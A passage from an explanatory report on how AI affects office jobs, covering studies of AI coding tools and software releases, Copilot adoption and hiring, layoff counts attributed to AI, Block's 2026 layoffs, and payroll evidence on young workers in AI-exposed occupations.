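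The three years end in September 2028. Walmart already tracks which types of job are growing, shrinking or holding steady, so it can decide how to train people. Those records, unlike the company's total headcount, could show whether it is avoiding hires in its offices.

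## Software teams: more code, fewer extra releases

A chatbot's answer to a customer's question completes the job, but someone has to check new code, combine it with the rest of the program and release it before customers can use it. AI is very good at writing code, so software teams are a good test of whether greatly speeding up one step leads an employer to need fewer people.

### A company that ordered twice the output

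In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the results. The unnamed company has several hundred engineers and doesn't limit their use of AI coding tools. It measures output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging them into the shared program.

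The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare them with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 percent. In the main estimate, using AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent. The rest of the increase occurred among AI users and non-users alike, and the data can't show whether better AI models, automated review or something else caused it. The 46 percent is uncertain because two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

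The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reverse earlier changes fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

The company had apparently not cut its developers, although the study didn't examine staffing. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer 2.1-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of them may have been managers returning to coding. At the old rate, the company would have needed 3.1 times as many developers to produce this much code. It would hardly have tripled its engineering staff to do so, so the difference shouldn't be counted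 as avoided hires.

### What happened to code review

The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company relied mainly on AI to keep up. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.

People still reviewed more code than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number reviewed by a person rose from 89 to about 211, but the number without human review also rose, from 11 to about 99. Reviews became more superficial too, as the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

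Careful review remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written comment took more than 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company sped up overall by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed code through to release, when developers publish a new version of a program. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier.

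The table shows how much each of three kinds of tool added to a developer's weekly output about five to seven months after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents complete a whole task alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a project is a separate collection of code.

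| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Some of the increase in commits may reflect developers adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23 percent more commits in the long run.

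Customers did not use more software in total. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. Yet the apps released each month in 2025 attracted about as many ratings in total in their first three months as those released each month in 2024. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads also didn't increase for new apps in Google's Play Store or new extensions for its Chrome browser. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. The data exclude most software that large firms write for their own use, and demand for that software could be much stronger.

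### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how a large gain in one step becomes a small gain overall:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Let p be the share of the work that gets faster and s be how many times faster it gets. A 180 percent increase in commits means s = 2.8. If the steps run one after another, an overall gain of 30 percent implies that p is about 36 percent. The release figure excludes autonomous agents, and excluding them from the commits too gives s = 2.4 and a p of about 40 percent.

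Suppose a team of 100 spends 36 percent of its time writing code. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, 13 people can do the coding that took 36, but the team still needs the other 64 for everything else. It could ship as much as before with 77 people, or 30 percent more with all 100. If its employer wanted 30 percent more releases anyway, AI would let it avoid 30 hires, and no one would lose a job. Even if writing code took no time, the team would still need 64 people, so output per person could rise by at most 56 percent.

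The formula assumes people who save time on coding can move to the slower steps. If they can't, unreviewed code piles up and the gain is smaller. It also assumes each release needs as much review as before, but developers using interactive agents changed about 8.4 times as many lines of code for 1.2 times as many releases, or roughly seven times as many lines per release. Some of the extra code is wordier, which adds to reviewers' work. Some releases may also contain more improvements, in which case counting releases understates the gain. The formula also doesn't account for teams working on several steps at once or for demand for the additional software.

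Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. An elasticity of zero would mean that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of human effort, while at one or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of effort. Under their estimates, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent if people there worked the same hours.

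### Hiring at firms that bought Copilot

In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) found that firms that adopted Copilot, one of the first widely used AI coding tools, were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because they hired more people at entry level. The new hires listed about 5 percent more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills. The researchers, from LinkedIn and GitHub, used records of tens of thousands of firms over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. They interpret the result as a sign that higher productivity and new tasks outweigh displacement.

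Like manufacturers that bought robots, however, firms that bought Copilot may already have been growing faster. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,425 large firms that used a GitHub platform for managing code. Firms that later bought Copilot had expanded their software engineering staff by 15.6 percent in 2021–2022, compared with 10.3 percent at the others. A simple comparison in these data also links Copilot to slightly more engineers.

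To get around this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when each customer's GitHub contract was due for review. The dates were already fixed when Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023, so some firms heard the sales pitch earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Twelve months after a review, the share of firms using Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and technical hiring was about 8 percent lower. If the whole decline came from the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, their hiring fell by about 36 percent.

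Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 percent at these firms. Hiring of staff who run computer systems, and who write less code, did not detectably change, and neither did the rate at which technical staff left. This matches the warehouse pattern of fewer hires and no extra layoffs. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 65 percent for all technical hiring and 1 to 85 percent for junior engineers.

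A small saving in labour can cause a large fall in hiring, which could explain a 36 percent drop even though the tool was mostly autocomplete at the time. If autocomplete raises releases by 10 percent, a firm can ship as much as before with about 9 percent fewer people. The firms in the sample hired the equivalent of about 30 percent of their staff each year, so if technical hiring ran at the same rate, they could make the whole reduction by hiring 30 percent fewer people for one year. Hiring would then recover, unless the tools kept improving. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in technical headcount after a year, possibly because a 9 percent reduction at about a fifth of the firms lowers the average by less than 2 percent.

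In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) cite the increase in entry-level hiring at Copilot adopters as part of the evidence that AI does not replace workers everywhere. The contract dates weaken that argument because they suggest that at least part of the increase came from firms that were expanding anyway. The dates don't establish how the newer agents affect hiring, since Raymond and Dillon measured effects mostly from 2023 and 2024.

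### Measuring an engineer's work

In October 2026 Amazon, which had cut many engineers in its two large rounds of layoffs, revised its guideline for the role of software engineer. Senior engineers wrote in a memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), that AI would be at the centre of the job but that Amazon should judge engineers by long-term results for customers, the business and their teams. They called counts of AI use and of code changes "deeply flawed" because engineers who try to raise them may waste money and make programs more complicated. They also conceded that long-term results take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, and that for now the counts track those results well.

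Amazon can plan warehouse staffing from the number of items. The engineering memo gives no comparable unit, so Amazon can't turn a gain in coding speed into a staffing plan as easily. Warehouse workers also pick only items that customers have already ordered, but there may be no demand for the extra code.

### Redesigning the work around AI

A warehouse has bottlenecks too. If robots sped up only picking, items would pile up at the packing stations. Amazon could expect to halve the labour at its Shreveport warehouse because it had automated several steps together. By the formula, machines can halve the labour per item only if they speed up at least half of the work, however fast they are. If coding is 36 percent of a software team's work, faster coding alone can't halve the team.

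Demirer recommends a similar redesign for software. He advises firms to make teams smaller, move people to the late stages where work piles up, and rethink procedures that predate AI, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. The company that ordered its output doubled had begun such a redesign when it sent changes through automated review and approval.

Later agents may remove the review bottleneck. Autonomous agents already increase the number of pull requests more than the number of commits, because they prepare the whole request themselves. Interactive agents increased the number of files changed by 187 percent, above the 59 percent ceiling, which suggests that they also do some of the work of that stage. Both studies of coding output end in the first half of 2026, and the tools have improved since. If AI made 80 percent of the work, rather than 36 percent, 2.8 times faster,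 output per person would roughly double, and 49 people could ship as much as 100 did before.

Large firms may benefit from AI more slowly because much of their software is old. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase not clearly different from zero. Automated review is widely used but less well proven, since the study had no data on outages or on how easily developers could maintain the code later.

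If the bottleneck disappears, the number of engineers will depend on how much more software their employers want. Amazon seems to have had unmet demand. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Galetti (2026) writes that non-technical staff who wanted a program used to need a technical team and a place in its schedule. When she invited her human resources organisation to build tools with AI, more than 1,500 people took part within a few weeks. One of them replaced a manual process of nearly four hours with an automatic check that takes a second, which Galetti says saves tens of thousands of hours a year. Even 20,000 hours is about ten full-time jobs, so cheaper software may eliminate some office work outside the software teams.

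## Layoffs blamed on AI compared with cuts for cost and overhiring

Few companies let researchers follow their work closely, so the main public evidence about why office jobs disappear at most large employers is the reason the employer gives when it announces a layoff. Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, has counted how many announced job cuts employers attribute to AI.

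Announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI rose from about 55,000 in all of 2025 to about 142,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, while total announced cuts fell. Either AI is eliminating more jobs, or employers now blame AI for cuts they would once have explained differently.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and reason. It draws on mass layoff data from state labour departments, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026). Employers supply the reasons, and Challenger doesn't verify them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

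An announced job cut can be a layoff, the elimination of an open position or the withdrawal of a hiring plan, according to CME Group, and it may happen immediately, later or never. The count therefore includes some avoided hires, but only those that employers announce.

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, notes that this tally leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink through attrition. Salesforce, for example, said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left, and a tally of layoffs would miss that part of its reduction. Challenger counted about 193,000 layoffs from 2023 to October 2026. The two totals are close, but both depend on what employers announce, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

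Challenger also counts hiring plans, but these are a poor measure of the missing hires because most recruitment is never announced and a few large employers account for most of the plans. Leaving out seasonal jobs, employers announced about 191,000 planned hires in the first eleven months of 2026, up from about 125,000 a year earlier. For the same reasons, this increase doesn't show that firms in general are hiring more.

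The categories of reasons overlap too. "Restructuring" and "closing" describe what an employer did, while "AI" and "economic conditions" describe why. If a company shuts a support centre because a chatbot now answers most questions, the cut could reasonably go under closing, AI or cost-cutting. Amazon's October 2025 announcement mentioned AI but didn't claim that it had replaced anyone, so it would be just as hard to classify.

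### AI and the other reasons

In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 job cuts. They cited AI for 20,992 (28 percent) and market and economic conditions for 25,107 (33 percent). Human Resources Director reports that closings, restructuring and voluntary buyouts accounted for much of the remaining 29,222.

The table compares the first eleven months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and the 2026 total comes from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The 2026 figure for economic conditions is Lichtenberg's total through October plus November's cuts. DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, which oversaw large cuts to the federal workforce in 2025.

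| Reason given | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Market and economic conditions | 245,086 | 155,638 | −36% |
| DOGE cuts to federal staff and contractors | 293,753 | – | – |
| All other reasons | 577,288 | 394,479 | −32% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

In 2025 the "other" row included 178,531 cuts from closings and 128,255 from restructuring. Cost-cutting was a separate category, and it was large in some months. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists it as the leading reason that month, with 50,437 cuts, ahead of AI with 31,309. But nearly every layoff cuts costs, so this category may mostly contain cuts for which employers gave no more specific reason.

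In 2025, employers cited AI for 54,836 of 1,206,374 job cuts, or 4.5 percent, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026). By November 2026, the year-to-date share was 21 percent.

### More automation or a new label?

The federal cuts of 2025 distort this comparison because they had little to do with AI or business conditions. Without them, the total for the first eleven months of 2025 drops to 877,068, and the fall in 2026 shrinks from 41 to 21 percent. Removing all government cuts from both years gives a similar result. Excluding only the 2025 federal cuts also raises AI's share of that year's total from 4.7 to 6.2 percent, so the share roughly tripled by 2026 instead of more than quadrupling. AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000, while cuts for all other reasons, with the same exclusion, fell by a third.

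Total announced layoffs fell by about 185,000, which relabeling alone cannot explain, because changing the stated reason for a layoff does not change the total. Retail and warehousing account for about three-quarters of the fall. Announced cuts dropped by 77 percent, or roughly 71,000 jobs, in each industry. Few of those were office jobs, so the lower total is weak evidence about office layoffs.

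Technology companies are a better place to look for relabelling because they were the main ones citing AI until November 2026. From January to October, AI-attributed cuts in all industries were about 73,000 higher than a year earlier, but technology companies announced only about 30,000 more cuts in total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts financial technology (fintech) firms separately, and their cuts rose by about 11,000 through November. Fintech firms cited AI for most of their cuts in May, according to the *Challenger Report* (2026). Even if every additional cut in both industries was due to AI, about 32,000 of the extra AI-attributed cuts came either from other industries or from technology firms that would have given another reason a year earlier.

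The second possibility wouldn't prove that employers were misleading anyone, because technology firms may have finished correcting their pandemic overhiring just as AI began to take over work. One kind of layoff would then really have replaced another. Knowing which occupations were cut would help distinguish between the two explanations, but Challenger's totals don't list them.

The monthly figures are another reason for caution, because they vary more erratically than the pace at which firms automate. Employers cited AI for 31,309 cuts in October 2025 but only 142 that December. The number reached a record of 38,579 in May 2026, fell to 1,265 in October and rose to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and their timing depends on budgets and reporting dates as well as technology.

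### The two plans behind November's jump

November's increase seems to come largely from two companies outside the technology industry. The consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble said it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

Challenger's breakdown by state and industry allows a rough estimate of the size of the Procter & Gamble and Allstate plans. Consumer products companies announced about 14,500 more cuts than in November 2025, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced about 14,400 more. Insurers and employers in Illinois, where Allstate is based, each announced about 5,100 more. If these increases are mostly the two companies' plans, and if Challenger attributed those plans to AI, they account for roughly 19,500 of the month's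 20,992 AI-attributed cuts. The remaining 1,500 or so would be close to October's total.

Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast have proposed that a plan citing AI must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The Procter & Gamble and Allstate announcements come closer than most to meeting this standard. Procter & Gamble named a part of its business, a range for the reduction and a date, so outsiders can later check whether the company made and shipped as much with fewer people. Allstate was less specific. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) connects Allstate's cuts to AI efficiency projects, but that explanation doesn't identify which tasks the software will do.

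Procter & Gamble's plan resembles Amazon's warehouse plan more than an office layoff. Product supply is the part of the company that makes and moves goods, and CFi.CN describes the method as automation. The company could also carry out much of the plan through attrition. A workforce shrinks by 20 percent over four years if 5.4 percent of staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, and by 30 percent if 8.5 percent leave. Challenger nevertheless counted the announcement in a single month.

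If the estimate is right, more than two-thirds of November's AI-attributed cuts were in factories, warehouses and the jobs that support them. Allstate's cuts are more relevant to offices, because handling policies and claims is mostly office work. Allstate can also count its claims, so it could calculate how many fewer people it needs, much as Amazon does for parcels. Others could check the result only if Allstate published the number of claims and the number of staff who settle them.

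### Block's 4,000 layoffs

Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, made a much broader claim about AI when it announced in late February 2026 that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", according to Kurtenbach (2026). Block had invested heavily in such tools and built one of its own, called Goose.

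Many observers suspected that Block was correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. Amrita Ahuja, its chief financial and operating officer, responded by citing gross profit per employee, a measure of output per worker. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. The table combines her figures, reported in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’* (Estrada, 2026) and Fortune (2026), with headcounts mainly from Parameter, a financial news site.

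| | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | About $500,000 |
| 2023 (peak) | About 13,000 | Little changed |
| 2024 | – | About $750,000 |
| 2025 | More than 10,000 | About $1 million |
| 2026, after the layoffs | Fewer than 6,000 | About $2 million (target) |

Ahuja told Fortune, "I don't think this is about bloat," and said Block was giving its teams tools that let them work more efficiently. If overhiring had been the whole problem, gross profit per employee should have fallen during the hiring spree and then recovered, as claims per worker did at the insurer in the earlier example. At Block, gross profit per employee barely changed while headcount more than tripled, and by 2025, before the big layoff, it was already twice its 2019 level.

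The day after the announcement, Dorsey conceded part of the critics' case. Payment Expert (2026) quotes his statement that "we over-hired during Covid" because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, which Block merged in mid-2024. He added that lending, banking and "buy now, pay later" loans had made the business more complex, so the earlier growth in staff was not all waste.

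Block's announcements and earlier job cuts also count against a pure AI explanation. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) appeared on 7 February, and less than three weeks later the figure was about 40 percent. AI could not have improved enough in that time to explain the increase, though Block's leaders may have been considering the larger cut all along. Fortune reports that their options included a single "bold, decisive" restructuring. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that Block had been reorganising and repeatedly cutting jobs since 2024, while its share price lagged.

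### How many people Block would otherwise have needed

Block expected a gross profit of $12.2 billion in 2026, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. Dividing that by gross profit per employee in earlier years gives the number of people it would have needed at each level of productivity:

| Gross profit per employee | Staff needed for $12.2 billion |
|---|---|
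| $500,000 (2019) | 24,400 |
| $650,000 (2019, raised by 30 percent for inflation) | 18,800 |
| $750,000 (2024) | 16,300 |
| $1 million (2025) | 12,200 |
| $2 million (target for 2026) | 6,100 |

The first row probably overstates how many jobs Block avoided (more than 18,000), because it is based on staff growing in proportion to gross profit. That is unlikely for a software company, since the same payment app can serve a million customers or ten million. If Block needed one more employee for every additional $1 million of gross profit after 2019, instead of two, it would need about 14,100 people in 2026.

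The comparison with 2025 is more useful because it covers only one year. At the 2025 ratio, Block would have needed about 12,200 people, roughly 2,000 more than it had. Its plan therefore amounts to about 4,000 layoffs and 2,000 avoided hires. Growing output with less labour per unit fits the warehouse pattern, but Block planned to reduce labour per unit mostly through layoffs.

Gross profit per employee can't establish that AI made this possible, because Block's target followed almost automatically from its decision to cut 40 percent of its staff. With 60 percent of the workforce left and gross profit about 20 percent higher, gross profit per employee doubles (1.2 divided by 0.6), whatever the reason for the cut.

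The earlier rise, from about $500,000 to $1 million, is also hard to attribute mainly to AI. Half of it had happened by 2024, when most AI coding tools still only suggested code as a developer typed. Merging the two organisations and cutting about a quarter of the staff after the 2023 peak are more obvious causes. Gross profit can also grow without much extra work. Klarna's interest income rose partly because it made longer loans, and Block had also expanded its lending.

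To double output per person, AI would have to speed up at least half of Block's work, no matter how fast the AI was, according to the bottleneck formula used for software teams. That is conceivable for programming with automated review, but Block also has to deal with regulators, fraud and merchants. It could reach the target more easily by abandoning projects, which would reduce the work rather than automate it.

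Block's layoff could pay for itself even if AI did none of the work. The company expected to spend $450 million to $500 million on it, mostly on severance and benefits. If each of the 4,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, Block would recover the money in about seven months, as long as gross profit did not fall.

Block's gross profit may hold up for some time even if Dorsey is wrong, because existing customers keep making payments and repaying loans after the people who built the products have left. Meeting the $12.2 billion target would therefore not by itself confirm his argument. The better test is whether Block can keep developing products and controlling its losses over several years without rehiring for the same work.

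Dorsey admits that overhiring explains some of Block's excess staff, but it doesn't easily explain cutting the workforce to 6,000. Given Block's growth, that cut looks more like a bet on how much AI will be able to do than a return to normal staffing.

### The case that firms exaggerate

Critics call it AI washing when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in early 2026 that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news, since investors would rather hear about new technology than about past overhiring. It also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker across the economy should be growing faster.

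The second argument is weaker for a single firm, or for an early stage of automation. Even if AI had replaced all 142,393 people whose layoffs employers blamed on it in 2026, they would be about 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million people employed in the United States. Producing the same output without them would raise national output per worker by about 0.1 percent, too little to distinguish from its usual fluctuations.

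Dorsey had a reason to emphasise AI, and Block's shares rose more than 20 percent in early trading after the announcement. But the rise doesn't show that investors believed him. Part of it may have been a response to the strong results Block published at the same time, which showed that gross profit had grown 24 percent in a year. The savings on wages would also have pleased investors with or without AI.

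The research firm Forrester uses "AI-washing" more broadly. According to Fortune (2026), the term covers both vaguely citing AI to justify cuts made for other reasons and laying people off too early, in expectation of savings that AI has yet to deliver. In the second case AI is the cause, because the company would otherwise have kept the staff, but no software has taken over the work yet. If the savings don't arrive, the remaining employees have to do more, service gets worse or the company rehires, as Klarna did when it brought back some human support agents.

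Spending on AI can also lead to layoffs by leaving less money for salaries, as Zuckerberg said happened at Meta. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles."

These distinctions make the 21 percent share an unreliable estimate of automation. It includes cuts to jobs that software already does, cuts to jobs that managers hope it will do, cuts made to free money for computers, and some cuts that have nothing to do with AI. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, concluded in a report cited by Fortune that the idea of AI upending the job market "remains largely speculative". The report came out before the surge in AI-attributed cuts in the spring of 2026, but that surge reflects the reasons employers gave and would not necessarily have changed the lab's view.

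### The case that firms keep quiet

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI. Mentioning it can frighten the remaining staff, who may then be slower to help introduce it, and can attract attention from politicians, as Amazon found. A company that cuts jobs because of AI can truthfully call the cuts a restructuring, and Challenger would then count them under another reason.

New York State's layoff notices are the clearest sign of companies' reluctance to cite automation. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices between March 2025 and February 2026 ticked the box for automation. If 2 percent of companies had been inclined to tick it, the chance of finding none among 160 would be about 4 percent.

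Over a similar period, employers across the country cited AI for 4.5 percent of the job cuts they announced. That is a share of jobs, while the New York figure is a share of companies, and a few large employers can account for many jobs. But the New York question covers any robot or ordinary software that contributed to a layoff, and it would be surprising if none had done so at any of those companies in nearly a year. Companies probably read the question narrowly or prefer not to answer it.

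A few service firms reported AI layoffs to the New York Fed, so managers seem more willing to acknowledge AI's role in a survey than on an official form. This doesn't prove that companies concealed anything, because the survey came six months after the count of New York notices, and some of the layoffs reported in it would have been too small to require a notice.

A company can also truthfully give investors and the state different answers, because a letter to shareholders is largely about the future and the state notice covers the causes of a current layoff. The company can tell shareholders that AI will let it manage with fewer people, but leave the box on the notice blank because no particular system has replaced anyone so far.

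Goldman Sachs' figures give a rough way to judge whether employers overstate AI's role in job cuts more than they understate it. In June 2026, the bank's economists estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, net of any jobs it added there. Employers cited AI for 101,743 cuts in the first half of the year, or about 17,000 a month, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). If announcements missed most of the jobs lost to AI, the announced figure would probably be well below Goldman's, but it is higher. The comparison is loose because Goldman's figure is a modelled net loss, while the announced figure is a gross count that includes cuts planned for later years and cuts that may never happen.

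## Payroll records: young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Payroll records show when each employee joined and left, whatever reason the employer gives, so they can reveal a drop in hiring that layoff counts miss. If offices are following warehouses, the first sign should be fewer new hires, starting with people in their early twenties, because few of them already have a job they can keep.

### The ADP study

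In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP. ADP runs payrolls for about one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). The researchers followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. Fixing the set keeps ADP's gains and losses of clients from being mistaken for hiring or layoffs, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed in the meantime. Large firms and AI-exposed occupations are overrepresented, so the sample represents the whole economy poorly but office work at large employers fairly well.

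The study sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using a score based on GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. Software developers and customer service staff are among the most exposed.

The August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. It compared exposure groups within the same firm to remove the effect of shocks to individual firms. Suppose a firm has a bad year, and its young staff fall from 100 to 90 in the least exposed jobs and from 100 to 78 in the most exposed. The bad year accounts for the drop to 90 in both groups, and the remaining drop from 90 to 78 is a relative decline of 13 percent.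 The estimate rose to 16 percent with data through September 2025.

### The August 2026 revision

The current version has data to June 2026, and its new headline figure, 19 percent, is a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

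This figure doesn't remove firm-level shocks. The estimates that do have become less certain, partly because of an improved method for matching job titles to occupations. The table gives the relative change for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, each of which is roughly 1 percent.

| Comparison inside firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | −11.7 | −10.5 |
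| Same rules for choosing firms, data to June 2026 | −5.3 (could be zero) | −12.8 |
| Looser rules, data to June 2026 | −6.8 | −11.3 |

The comparison within firms bears most directly on avoided hires because it shows whether an employer changed its mix of staff. In the revision, its result for the most exposed jobs roughly halved, while the headline result grew. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the revision, acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused. The evidence within firms is now weaker, but the second most exposed group still shows a clear decline.

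Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated hires from departures. They counted a hire when someone joined a firm's payroll from one month to the next, and a departure when someone left it. Both have become less common since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so a wave of dismissals can't explain the gap. But hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs after 2022. This matches the warehouse pattern of fewer hires without more departures.

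Employers don't seem to have responded by paying recruits less. Starting base pay for young people has no obvious link to how exposed their jobs are to AI, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

### Interest rates and timing

Several things other than AI changed for young office workers after 2020. The paper tests some of them by adding controls to a comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows the estimated gap, in percentage points, in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25. It gives estimates for two fixed sets of firms.

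| Control | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (borderline) | −5.9 (could be zero) |
| All three | −8.0 (could be zero) | −5.1 (could be zero) |

According to Axios, Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists who traced the early peak in job postings, blame "a classic macroeconomic shock", the steep rise in interest rates. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimates in the table. But the control is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, and it mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods. If higher rates affected office work in a new way in 2022, the control would not capture that effect.

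The later data are stronger evidence against interest rates as the main explanation. Rates stopped rising in 2023 and have since fallen, yet the gap kept widening until mid-2026. Rates may still explain part of it. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hiring where exposure to AI was highest.

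The timing objection is harder to answer. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that almost half of the decline in the ADP data had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT had been available for seven months, and few large firms could have reorganised their work around it by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have accepted part of this argument. Their comparison within firms shows a notable decline only from 2024, so they attribute at least some of the earlier fall to other causes.

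During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in the most exposed jobs, many of which they could do from home, than in the least exposed jobs. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That relative gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the most exposed jobs lost about 17 more points by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the pandemic boom were only unwinding, the relative decline should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

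That rules out a simple return to normal, but a slow change that began in 2020 could also explain the fall. The drop was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points over the next three and a half years, or a little under 5 a year. On average, then, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. AI could instead have taken over just as the pandemic effect ended, but that explanation requires two causes rather than one.

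### Remote work, education and overhiring

Remote work is an obvious possible cause of a slow change that began in 2020, since new staff are harder to train at a distance. New York Fed economists quoted by Axios think it has "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work.

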